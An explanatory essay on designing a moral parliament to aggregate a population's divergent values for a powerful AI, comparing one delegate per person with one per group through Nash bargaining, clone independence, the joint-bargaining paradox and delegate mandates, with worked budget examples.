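# One delegate per person or one per group of like-minded people: how to represent divergent values in a moral parliament

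## The moral parliament and its two possible lists of delegates

A moral parliament is a method for reaching one decision when values conflict. Delegates represent the conflicting values, bargain with one another and vote, and whoever set up the parliament acts on the result. A person can imagine the debate, or a computer can simulate it. Philosophers devised the method for an individual who does not know which moral theory is right. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later borrowed it to decide what a very powerful AI should do for a population whose members disagree.

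The original moral parliament was designed for one person torn between moral theories, so its delegates can only represent theories. A population contains people as well as the views they hold, so the designer of its parliament can either give each person a delegate or group people who think alike and give each group one delegate.

### A parliament for one person

In *Moral uncertainty*, a short blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) started from the difficulty of calculating expected value when unsure which moral theory is right. A person who is unsure only about facts can multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and pick the action with the highest total. But suppose someone gives some probability to total utilitarianism, on which the sum of happiness matters, and the rest to average utilitarianism, on which happiness per head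 matters. Creating one new person, happy but less so than everyone already alive, might add 5 units to the total and take 2 off the average. Whatever the probabilities, it is hard to see how to compare these two figures. Other theories reject maximising expected value altogether.

Bostrom's answer was to imagine a parliament. The person assigns each rival theory a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) and gives it delegates in proportion. The delegates trade support across issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. The option with the most votes wins, but while they bargain, the delegates assume that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This assumption keeps a bare majority from deciding everything.

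A person might assign 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates then get their way on nearly every issue. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most issues to get their way on the one they care about most, so the person lives selfishly except for donating part of their income to research on threats to human survival. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor, somewhat under-determined, and did not think it was exactly correct.

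Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the first formal write-up of the idea, which they date to 2006, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their simplest parliament has a hundred seats, one for each percentage point of credence. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30 per cent to a view that also counts animals such as pigs, 10 per cent to one that counts clams as well, and 20 per cent to a flat ban on eating pork. These views therefore get 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates, so one person's credences fill the whole parliament. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, which few would put first but none strongly opposes.

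### From credences to head counts

In real legislatures, voters elect representatives of different ideologies in proportion to how many people hold each one, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) observes in a discussion of how to steer AI agents. The AI parliament in the same paper instead allocates delegates by credence. If people think utilitarianism is 40 per cent likely to be correct, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics 30 per cent each, the AI simulates delegates in those proportions. A population of 40 per cent utilitarians, 30 per cent Kantians and 30 per cent followers of virtue ethics would produce the same seating plan, but the numbers would measure how many people hold each view rather than how likely it is to be correct. A credence is one mind's estimate of what is true, so a good argument should shift it. The people counted in a population share may have no doubts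 at all, and they may have to live with the consequences of losing.

Both readings appear in Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, a program the research organisation built for donors dividing money among charities. A donor equally confident in Kantianism and common-sense morality might seat ten delegates for each. Rethink Priorities also used the program to model the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. It based the proportions of delegates on a 2019 survey in which about 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12 per cent with other forms of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with duty-based ethics. The delegates still represented worldviews rather than people, and two thirds of them represented various kinds of utilitarianism. The survey asked only which view people identified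 with most, so a respondent torn between two views was counted as a full supporter of one. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that the survey did not measure uncertainty within individuals.

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a version of the program for healthcare budgets. In it, users fill the parliament with representatives of each individual and add more delegates for a worldview when several individuals share it. A footnote also allows several delegates for a single participant who is unsure. Ten convinced utilitarians would therefore have ten identical delegates, and one undecided participant might have two different ones.

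### Coherent extrapolated volition

An older proposal for steering an AI by the wishes of all humanity counts individual people from the start. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what programmers should have a superintelligent AI do, given that the programmers may be wrong about morality. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if better informed and more reflective. In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's decision and says that his volition is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolation can also change more than a person's factual beliefs. Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred while sincerely believing that hatred never justifies killing. If he grew into the person he wishes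 to be, he would disown that desire.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which is the part of people's extrapolated volitions on which they agree. Agreement increases as more people share a wish and as they hold it more strongly or after more settled reflection, and it decreases as others oppose it. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent.

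Yudkowsky treated the individual person as the unit to be represented. He had in mind a detailed model of each person's mind, took the billions of people alive today as the base, and denied that programmers deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He did allow for shortcuts. An AI might predict a whole population more reliably than any one member of it, and conclude with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree on some proposition. Such pooling estimates what individuals want without giving any group its own seat.

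The parliament is a way to settle conflicts that remain between people's extrapolated volitions. Arbital's online reference entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives each person's extrapolated volition equal weight, which is already a claim about fairness. It then brings in Bostrom's model, whose delegates originally represented moral theories, so that a minority can use much of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most. Vegans, for instance, could get a majority with no strong feelings on the matter to agree to protect animals. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that Bostrom's post had a different purpose and describes the adapted scheme as one in which delegates represent billions of humans. In Cederborg's thought experiment, every individual has a delegate who represents that individual's interests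 perfectly.

Delegates who each represent one person also exist outside thought experiments. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents, each based on one person's views, deliberate in that person's place. Legislatures pool voters partly because millions of delegates could not hold a debate. Software weakens that reason considerably, so a designer who still wants to pool people needs a different reason.

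### Rosters, blocs and mandates

These authors refer to theories, worldviews, ideologies and volitions. What these have in common is a value system, which is a person's or group's ranking of outcomes, including the rates at which they would trade one value for another. Two people who both prize liberty and equality have different value systems if they would give up different amounts of one for the other.

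A delegate is a real or simulated representative that bargains and votes for one person or one bloc. A bloc is a set of people with similar values who share one delegate or one team of identical delegates. The roster lists every delegate and whom each represents. A delegate's mandate is the ranking of outcomes that the designer tells it to pursue. If a delegate represents one person, its mandate might be that person's present values or, as in CEV, their extrapolated volition.

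### The bargain as a formula

Bostrom left the bargaining itself vague. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, supplied a precise version by borrowing the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool of economics. Economists ordinarily apply it to people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made moral theories the players, and a parliament for a population can put people, or blocs of people, back in their place. The weighted form of the solution is the outcome that makes this product as large as possible:

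∏ᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^wᵢ

The letter i stands for any one of the parties to the bargain. The utility uᵢ measures how good the outcome is by party i's own value system, and dᵢ is the utility that party i gets if the parties strike no bargain. The full list of these fallback utilities is the disagreement point. The difference uᵢ − dᵢ is party i's gain, and an outcome is eligible only if it leaves no party worse off than disagreement would. The exponent wᵢ is the bargaining weight, which sets how strongly that gain counts, and the sign ∏ means multiplying the results for all the parties. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set each theory's weight equal to the person's credence in it. A parliament for a population needs another source of weights, most obviously the number of people each party represents. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every exponent squares every product and leaves the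 order of the outcomes unchanged.

For example, suppose two parties can choose between outcome X, which gives them utilities of 4 and 1, and outcome Y, which gives them 2.5 and 2, and both get zero if they disagree. With equal weights of 1, the products of their gains are 4 for X and 5 for Y, so the solution is Y, even though X has the larger sum. If the first party has three times the weight of the second, its gain is cubed, the products become 64 and 31.25, and the solution is X. A better fallback can have the same effect as extra weight. With equal weights but a guaranteed utility of 2 for the first party if the talks fail, the products are 2 × 1 = 2 for X and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for Y, so the first party again gets X, the outcome it prefers.

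Measuring one party's utility in units half as large would double its gain from every outcome without changing which outcome the formula ranks first. The formula therefore doesn't need an exchange rate between one party's utility and another's, and no such rate was available in the case of total and average happiness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the formula satisfies clone independence, meaning that the outcome stays the same if one party is split into identical copies that divide its weight, or if such copies are merged.

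When an employer and a trade union negotiate, the disagreement point, which is what happens if they reach no bargain, is a matter of fact. The theories in one person's head are not really negotiating, so no such fact exists for them, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to choose. Their candidates include the worst available result for each party, a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and doing nothing. The designer of a parliament for an AI has real people to represent but faces much the same choice, since somebody must decide what the AI does when the delegates deadlock.

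Nash bargaining is one of several ways to run a moral parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer eight procedures, including ranked-choice voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged that bargaining handles one person's moral uncertainty less well than at least one version of the rule that maximises expected moral value. Bargaining is convenient, however, because we can calculate the effect of changing the list of delegates.

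### A hundred people and one budget

Suppose a hundred people must divide one budget among three projects. Sixty of them care only about project A, thirty only about B and ten only about C. Each person's utility is the share of the budget that goes to their project, so if A gets half the money, each of its sixty supporters has a utility of 0.5. If the hundred people reach no agreement, the money goes unspent and everyone's utility is zero.

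The example leaves out many of the complications of real disagreement. Each person cares about only one project and values the last pound spent on it as much as the first. Everyone within a group has exactly the same values, so they cannot disagree about what a shared delegate should do. Even so, a designer can draw up two different lists of delegates for these people, one with a delegate for each person and the other with a delegate for each group.

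| Roster | Delegates with mandate A | Delegates with mandate B | Delegates with mandate C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 60, each for one person | 30, each for one person | 10, each for one person | 100 |
| Per bloc | 1, for sixty people | 1, for thirty people | 1, for ten people | 3 |

On the per-person roster, counting everybody equally means giving all hundred delegates the same bargaining weight. The per-bloc roster doesn't determine the weights. The delegate for A might have a weight of 60, one for each person it represents, or the same weight as the delegate for C, which represents ten people.

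## How merging or splitting delegates changes bargaining power

If each bloc's delegate has a weight equal to the number of people it represents, having one delegate per bloc divides the budget exactly as having one per person does. If every bloc has the same weight, the division is different, and a project can gain or lose money merely because the designer put its supporters in two blocs instead of one. This assumes that everyone in a bloc wants exactly the same thing. When members differ, the designer also has to decide what their shared delegate should want.

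### Weighting a bloc by its size

Let a, b and c be the shares of the budget that go to projects A, B and C. On the per-person roster, each of the sixty delegates for A contributes one factor of a to the Nash product, so the whole product is a⁶⁰ × b³⁰ × c¹⁰. On the per-bloc roster, the one delegate for A has a weight of 60 and contributes a⁶⁰. The Nash product of every division of the budget is therefore the same on both rosters, and the same division maximizes it.

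Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive clone independence from the general rule behind this arithmetic:

x^α · x^β = x^(α+β)

Here x is the gain that two identical parties each receive from an outcome, and α and β are their weights. Replacing the two parties with one of weight α + β does not change the product. For a person unsure about morality, 40 per cent credence in a theory therefore has the same effect as 25 per cent in one copy of it and 15 per cent in another.

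Greaves and Cotton-Barratt contrast bargaining with "my favourite theory", which lacks this property. On this view, a person should follow the theory in which they have most credence. Someone with 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 30 per cent in each of two rivals would follow utilitarianism. If they listed two versions of utilitarianism separately, at 20 per cent each, they would follow one of the rivals instead, although their beliefs had not changed.

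Moving a little money from B to A raises a by some percentage, which counts sixty times in the product, and lowers b by some percentage, which counts thirty times. The product is largest when 60/a = 30/b = 10/c. Since the shares must add up to 1, both rosters give 60 per cent of the budget to A, 30 per cent to B and 10 per cent to C. Moving one more percentage point from B to A would lower the product by about 2.5 per cent.

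Shares match weights because moving a pound takes as much from one side as it gives to the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a version of this result for two theories and two options, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point. The bargain then gives each theory the same expected utility as a lottery in which a theory's chance of dictating the choice equals its weight. In their example, James divides a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare, and each cause gets a fraction equal to his credence in the theory that favours it. In the budget for a hundred people, the equivalent lottery would draw one person at random and fund that person's project.

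The merger is harmless even if some of the sixty supporters of A feel more strongly than others. The formula ignores the scale of each party's utility, so a lukewarm supporter adds as much weight to the bloc as a passionate one, just as their separate delegates would have had equal weight.

### Giving every bloc one equal delegate

Now suppose that the delegates for A, B and C each have a weight of 1. The product is a × b × c, which is largest when each project gets a third. A's share falls from 60 to 33 per cent, while C's rises from 10 to 33 per cent. Because A's delegate represents sixty people and C's represents ten, each supporter of C has six times the bargaining weight of each supporter of A.

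A trivial disagreement can undo much of this. Suppose that half of A's supporters want a green door on the project's office and half want a blue one, and that the designer counts them as two blocs of thirty, even though they still agree almost entirely about the budget. The product becomes a² × b × c, so A gets 50 per cent and B and C get 25 per cent each. If A's supporters were divided into three near-identical blocs, A would get 60 per cent, and with four it would get 67 per cent. In general, if A has k blocs and B and C have one each, A's share is k/(k + 2).

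Equal weights cause no distortion if the blocs are equal in size. Ten blocs of ten people would include six for A, three for B and one for C, so the shares would again be 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Giving the same weight to blocs of very different sizes distorts the shares, and the designer's judgement about which differences of opinion deserve a separate delegate then helps decide how much money each project gets.

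### The joint-bargaining paradox

Economists know a similar effect from negotiations over money. In 1977 the game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out that people can weaken their bargaining position by joining forces. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox. If three players must all agree on how to divide a sum, and get nothing if they fail, then by symmetry each gets a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one player, the pair gets half, so each member gets a quarter and the outsider's share rises to a half.

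Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, proposed a rule that treats a coalition as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, write the rule as a Nash product in which each person's exponent is one divided by the size of that person's group, so the exponents in every group add up to 1. Each member of the merged pair has an exponent of one half and the outsider has an exponent of 1, so the members get a quarter each and the outsider gets half. Bergantiños and colleagues also showed that the paradox doesn't depend on this one formula, because five other rules, which economists had designed for more general games, lead to the same result in this kind of bargaining.

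The two merged players each want money for themselves, whereas the supporters of A all want it to go to the same project. In both cases, people lose because merging replaces several weights of 1 with a single weight of 1. Chae and Heidhues attributed this to a loss of the "right to talk". Two people who bargain separately have two such rights, but they have only one after they merge, which benefits the outsider.

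Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, models bargaining as a two-stage procedure in which the right to talk is the chance to make the proposal that everyone considers. In the first stage, a randomly chosen member of each coalition proposes how everyone should divide the gains, and that member's partners must all accept. In the second stage, one coalition's proposal is chosen at random, and everyone outside that coalition must accept it. After a rejection, the talks may start again, or the proposer (in the first stage) or its whole coalition (in the second) may drop out and get only what it could have had alone.

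In an earlier model of Vidal-Puga's, every coalition's proposal was equally likely to be selected in the second stage, so a pair had no more chance than a single player. The 2005 model makes the chance proportional to the coalition's size, so each individual is equally likely to be the source of the final proposal, whether alone or in a group. If we apply Vidal-Puga's formula to the three players dividing a sum, each gets a third with or without the merger, so the paradox disappears.

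*Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) describes several models that link a player's weight, which is an exponent in the Nash formula, to its chance of making a proposal. In these models, a rejected proposal carries some risk that the talks will break down for good. As that risk becomes very small, the result approaches the weighted Nash solution, and each player's weight is the probability of being chosen to propose. A designer who gives a delegate for sixty people a weight of 60 is, in effect, letting it make sixty times as many proposals as a delegate for one person.

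Merging can help even when each group has a single voice. Chae and Heidhues found that this can happen outside "pure bargaining", in which nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. In an example from Vidal-Puga, three traders can produce about 5.19 together, but smaller groups can also produce something. The first two traders can each produce 1 alone, and their joint output without the third depends on whether they have private information that they cannot credibly share.

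| What the first two traders can produce together | Each one's payoff if they bargain separately | Each one's payoff after merging, equal chance per coalition | Each one's payoff after merging, chance proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (private information) | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |
| 2.5 (no private information) | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |

With private information, the two traders produce no more as a pair than they would separately, and merging leaves them slightly worse off if coalitions have equal chances to propose, but better off if the chances increase with size. Without private information, merging benefits them under both rules. Vidal-Puga (2012) showed in the published version of the paper that size-based chances remove the paradox in all convex games, those in which a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

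The paradox also depends on whether people who merge can still bargain as individuals. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai considers three players dividing a sum of money, two of whom value each extra unit less as they get more. These two receive half of the money between them if they bargain separately, but only a third if a single player represents them. Imai argues that a coalition need not have a single representative, because its members could sign a contract about sharing their winnings and go on bargaining as individuals. In earlier work with Naoki Watanabe, Imai had found that such coalitions don't change the division when players value every unit of money equally. People lose this option when a designer pools them behind one equally weighted delegate.

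Counting heads can also let a person who contributes nothing change the outcome. In another of Vidal-Puga's examples, two players must cooperate to produce one unit, and each gets half. A third person who contributes nothing then joins the second player's side. If each side's chance to propose is proportional to its size, the first player's share falls to 4/12, the second's rises to 7/12, and the third person gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this result by comparing the pair to a negotiator who must check any deal with a spouse, which leaves the other side with two people to convince. Others may find this odd, but the purpose of head-count weights in a moral parliament is to give people influence whether or not they have anything to offer the other side.

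### Between one weight per bloc and one weight per person

Equal weight for each bloc and equal weight for each person are two points on a continuous scale. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, started from a few general conditions, including a requirement of consistency, and identified the whole family of bargaining rules that meet them. Every rule in the family gives a group of c people bargaining power proportional to

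c^α

for some constant α that is zero or greater. At α = 0 every group has the same power, and at α = 1 power is proportional to size. At α = 1/2 it is proportional to the square root of size, so a group needs four times as many people to have twice the power.

In the budget example, the square roots of 60, 30 and 10 are about 7.75, 5.48 and 3.16, which give shares of about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. The last column below shows what A would get if the designer split A's sixty supporters into two blocs of thirty and kept the other groups unchanged.

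| α | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of A after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 56% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 64% |

If a bloc of c people has power c^α, splitting it in half produces two blocs with a combined power of 2 × (c/2)^α, which equals 2^(1−α) × c^α. When α is below 1, the multiplier 2^(1−α) is greater than 1, so splitting increases the bloc's total power. At α = 1/2, for example, the multiplier is about 1.41, so the two halves together have 41 per cent more power than the original bloc. When α is above 1, the multiplier is less than 1, so splitting reduces total power and identical blocs gain power by merging. The number of blocs makes no difference only when α = 1.

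The joint-bargaining paradox follows the same pattern. When two of three players merge, each of the two gets 25 per cent of the money at α = 0, 29 per cent at α = 1/2, 33 per cent at α = 1 and 40 per cent at α = 2. Without the merger, each would get 33 per cent whatever the value of α, because a group of one always has a power of 1.

For the same reason, a roster with one delegate per person gives the projects 60, 30 and 10 per cent at every value of α. The value of α matters only after the designer has pooled people. Chae and Moulin's conditions do not determine it, but anyone who also insists on clone independence must choose α = 1. Someone who prefers the square root, perhaps as a compromise between protecting small groups and respecting numbers, has to accept that results will depend on how people are divided into blocs. This also gives people a reason to present themselves as several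 groups.

### Unequal weights as copies

Weights can also be understood as numbers of players. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution had no exponents and treated both parties alike. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) showed that keeping all of Nash's conditions except equal treatment leaves the weighted solutions. He also showed that these are exactly the solutions that result from replicating the players in Nash's original, unweighted bargain.

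For example, two copies of one player and one copy of another, all unweighted, have the product x × x × y, or x²y. This is the same as the weighted product for two players with weights of 2 and 1. Copying players can produce any ratio of whole numbers in this way. Other ratios, such as the square root of 2 to 1, can be approximated as closely as one likes by using more copies. The textbook chapter *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) therefore states the result for replications "or limits of such replications".

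Given Kalai's result, a designer can interpret a weight of 60 as the combined weight of sixty people with identical values in a bargain that treats every participant alike. The weight need not mean that their cause is more important. The result doesn't establish that people, rather than value systems, should be treated alike. A designer who prefers to give each bloc equal weight is applying Nash's symmetry to blocs instead of to individual people.

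By the same mathematics, a player can often exploit an unweighted Nash bargain by pretending to be two independent agents, as *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) discusses. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution removes this advantage in some cases by giving every party the same fraction of the most that party could hope to get. In the budget example, everyone's best result is the whole budget for their own project, so everyone must receive the same fraction of it and each project gets a third. This holds with three delegates or a hundred, because adding a copy of a delegate adds no new requirement.

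The rule therefore gives the same result for both rosters because group size has no effect on the shares. A group of sixty people gets no more than a group of ten. Adding weights does not fix this. In a weighted version that Bergantiños and colleagues describe, each party's fraction is proportional to its weight. Three delegates with weights of 60, 30 and 10 would then receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent, but if a hundred equally weighted delegates represented the same three groups, each group would still get a third. Under the Nash solution, weighting a merged delegate by head count preserves the per-person result because that solution multiplies gains together. A designer who adopts another bargaining rule has to check whether merging delegates changes the result.

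It also matters whether the copies share a benefit or compete for it. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is no longer immune to replication if a player's copies can divide the payoff among themselves. Two people who split a sum under this rule get half each. If one of them poses as two people who each want their own money, each of the three claimants gets a third, so the impostor collects two thirds. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, distinguish conflictual from non-conflictual replication. The supporters of A are a non-conflictual case, since money for project A satisfies all of them at once. Sixty people who each wanted a grant for themselves would not count as clones under clone independence, however similar their character and circumstances.

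### When merging changes the disagreement point

Clone independence concerns the exponents and assumes that merging people leaves the disagreement point unchanged, which a careless designer might not ensure. Suppose that if the talks fail, the AI draws a delegate at random and gives the whole budget to that delegate's project. With a hundred delegates, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning the draw, but with three, each project has a one-in-three chance. The fallback is then worth a third of the budget to each party, so the bargain must give each project a third, even if A's delegate has a weight of 60. Any other division would leave somebody worse off than disagreement. To keep the rosters equivalent, each delegate's chance of being drawn must also be proportional to its weight.

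In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) extend the Nash solution to cases where several players can leave together. They conclude that each individual's disagreement utility should still be subtracted from their utility before multiplying, but that a group's threat to leave should only limit which outcomes are eligible. The threat changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise receive less than it could secure by leaving.

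Suppose that the ten supporters of C could secure 15 per cent of the budget for their project by leaving together, although none of them could secure anything alone. With one delegate per person, Vohra and Ray's solution raises C's share from 10 to 15 per cent, and A and B split the rest in proportion to their numbers, receiving about 57 and 28 per cent. If C's supporters could secure only 5 per cent by leaving, C's share would stay at 10 per cent.

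Suppose the designer now merges the ten into one party with a weight of 10 and enters the 15 per cent as that party's disagreement utility. Under the formula, C first receives its 15 per cent and then a tenth of the remaining 85. C ends up with 23.5 per cent, A with 51 per cent and B with 25.5 per cent. The weights haven't changed, but C has gained 8.5 percentage points because what the ten could obtain by leaving together is now the fallback of a single party. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep treating that amount as a limit on the outcome.

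### When a compromise is available

In the budget example, every change in weight moves some money, because no project can gain without another losing as much. Real disputes often include an option that both sides like nearly as well as their favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which one option is worth 1 to the first side and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. The sides may also choose a lottery over the options, and each side's disagreement utility is 0.

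The compromise wins outright as long as the first side has between 30 and 70 per cent of the total weight. Shifting a small probability from the compromise to the first side's favourite gives the first side 3 units of utility for every 7 the second loses. Since both start from 0.7, their percentage changes are in the same ratio, so the shift raises the Nash product only if the first side has more than 7/3 times the second's weight, or more than 70 per cent of the total.

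If sixty people support the first side and forty the second, both rosters lead to the compromise, although one delegate per person gives the first side 60 per cent of the weight and one equal delegate per bloc gives it 50 per cent. With eighty people against twenty, the per-bloc roster still leads to the compromise, but the per-person roster leads to a lottery with a one-third chance of the first side's favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise. That lottery gives the first side an expected utility of 0.8 and the second about 0.47.

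Splitting a bloc can likewise have no effect until it is split into enough parts. Suppose every bloc has equal weight. If the designer divides the first side into two identical blocs, its share of the weight rises from one half to two thirds, but the outcome is still the compromise. Dividing it into three raises its share to three quarters, and the outcome becomes a lottery with a one-in-six chance of the first side's favourite. The first side's expected utility is then 0.75 and the second's is about 0.58.

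Where the parties cannot use lotteries or divide what is at stake, a small difference in weight can change the whole result. In the earlier choice between outcome X, with utilities of 4 and 1, and outcome Y, with 2.5 and 2, X has the larger weighted product only if the first party has more than about 1.47 times the weight of the second. If the parties are blocs of sixty and forty people, weighting by size gives a ratio of 1.5 and selects X, while equal weights select Y. If one person moved from the larger bloc to the smaller, the ratio would fall to about 1.44, and both methods would select Y.

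## What a bloc's delegate is told to want

So far, everyone in a bloc has wanted the same thing, so their delegate could want it too. Suppose the designer instead pools the thirty supporters of B with the ten supporters of C, perhaps because the two projects are in the same region. Their shared delegate has a weight of 40, and A's delegate has a weight of 60. No single ranking of outcomes matches what all forty people want, so the designer has to decide which ranking their delegate will pursue.

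### Possible mandates

Economists who model bargaining between groups have often avoided this problem by making simplifying assumptions. According to Chae and Heidhues in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, some earlier models give a coalition the preferences of whichever agent negotiates for it, while others assume that all members have the same preferences and use those of a representative member. Chae and Heidhues instead construct the coalition's preferences from those of all its members.

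A designer who wants to do the same could tell the delegate to maximise the average of the members' utilities. This accounts for how much each member gains or loses, but it requires measuring their utilities on a common scale.

Copying one typical member is simpler and gives the delegate a complete set of trade-offs, but it is safe only under narrow conditions. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) describes a rule by Chae and Heidhues that lets one representative stand in for a "homogeneous" group. In such a group, all members have the same disagreement utility, and any two could swap utilities and the outcome would still be possible. The representative also considers only outcomes that give every member the same utility. The pooled bloc is not homogeneous. If one supporter of B swapped utilities with one supporter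 of C, the thirty supporters of B would no longer have equal utilities, and no division of the budget can produce that result.

The delegate could also follow the majority of its bloc on each issue. Imagine a bloc of five people facing three yes-or-no issues. Ann wants a yes only on the first, Ben only on the second and Cal only on the third, while Di and Ed want a yes on all three. Yes wins three to two on every issue, so Ann, Ben and Cal, who are most of the bloc, each lose on two of the three. Majority votes also establish only which way the delegate should push on each issue. To bargain, it also needs to know how much of one issue to give up for another.

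Lastly, the members could bargain among themselves over what their delegate should pursue. If they use the Nash formula, the delegate is told to maximise a weighted geometric average of the members' gains, which is the product of those gains, each raised to that member's share of the bloc's weight.

A bloc can also do without a common mandate where its members disagree. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga point out in *Bargaining and membership* that the multinational groups in the European Parliament usually don't act as single agents, because their members have not committed to the same policies. The groups make it easier to reach agreements that benefit all their members. A designer who copied this arrangement would keep a delegate for each person on every contested issue.

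### Pooling the supporters of B and C

Of the forty members, thirty have a utility of b and ten have a utility of c, so an averaging delegate maximises 0.75b + 0.25c. Moving a percentage point of the budget from C to B adds 0.75 of a point to this average and takes off 0.25, however little C has left. The delegate therefore wants all of the bloc's money to go to B. The Nash product for the whole parliament is

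a⁶⁰ × (0.75b + 0.25c)⁴⁰

and it is largest when A gets 60 per cent, B gets 40 per cent and C gets nothing. With delegates of their own, C's supporters would have won 10 per cent. Now they get what they would have had if the talks had failed, and the weight they brought to the bloc has raised B's share from 30 to 40 per cent. A delegate that copied a typical member, or followed the majority, would do the same to them.

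A delegate with the geometric mandate maximises b^0.75 × c^0.25. Raising this to the power of 40 gives b³⁰ × c¹⁰, which is what thirty separate delegates for B and ten for C would contribute. The shares go back to 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

| Mandate of the pooled delegate | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one delegate per person) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Average of members' utilities | 60% | 40% | 0% |
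| A typical member, or the majority view | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Highest possible utility for the worst-off member | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted geometric average | 60% | 30% | 10% |

A's share is the same in every row, so the choice of mandate there affects only the bloc's own members. It can also affect outsiders when a project appeals to both them and some of the bloc's members. Suppose A's supporters value each pound spent on a fourth project, D, at 80 per cent of a pound spent on A, and C's supporters value it at 80 per cent of a pound spent on C, while B's supporters consider D worthless. With a delegate for each person, half the budget goes to D, 30 per cent to B and 20 per cent to A. If an averaging delegate represents B and C, D gets about 82 per cent and B gets 18 per cent.

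| Roster and mandate | Utility of A's supporters | Utility of B's supporters | Utility of C's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delegate per person | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B and C pooled, averaging delegate | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| B and C pooled, geometric delegate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

This time averaging hurts the bloc's majority. Money for D satisfies A's delegate and also raises the pooled bloc's average a little, so the bloc's delegate gives up little by agreeing to it. That delegate treats the gains to C's supporters as offsetting the losses to B's supporters, who get nothing in return. A's supporters gain too, although their delegate's mandate and weight stay the same.

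### Products inside products, sums inside sums

The geometric mandate works for any bloc, not only this one. Let wᵢ be the weight that member i would have had alone, and let W be the total for the bloc. The delegate maximises the members' gains multiplied together, each with an exponent of wᵢ/W, and the parliament then raises the result to the power of W:

[∏ᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^(wᵢ/W)]^W = ∏ᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^wᵢ

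The right-hand side is what the members would have contributed separately. The bloc drops out of the formula, and would do so even if the designer grouped blocs into larger blocs, through any number of levels.

This does not happen when the delegate averages, because a power of a sum is not a product of powers. In a Nash bargain, a party with very little has a strong claim to the next pound because that pound is a large proportional gain for it. The parliament's formula protects whole blocs in this way, but an averaging delegate does not extend that protection to the people inside its bloc.

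Adding at both levels, like multiplying at both, makes the result independent of how the blocs are drawn. A utilitarian designer who skipped bargaining and maximised total utility would compare the values of 60a + 30b + 10c. Pooling B with C replaces the last two terms with 40 × (0.75b + 0.25c), which is the same amount. But each percentage point of the budget adds 60 to the total if it goes to A, 30 if it goes to B and 10 if it goes to C, and these figures never fall, so A gets the entire budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark that the utilitarian optimum can also be regarded as a bargaining solution, and that for a person unsure about morality it amounts to maximising expected moral value. Independence from how the blocs are drawn therefore can't settle which rule is best, since a rule with this property can still give forty people out of a hundred nothing.

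### A delegate without a utility function

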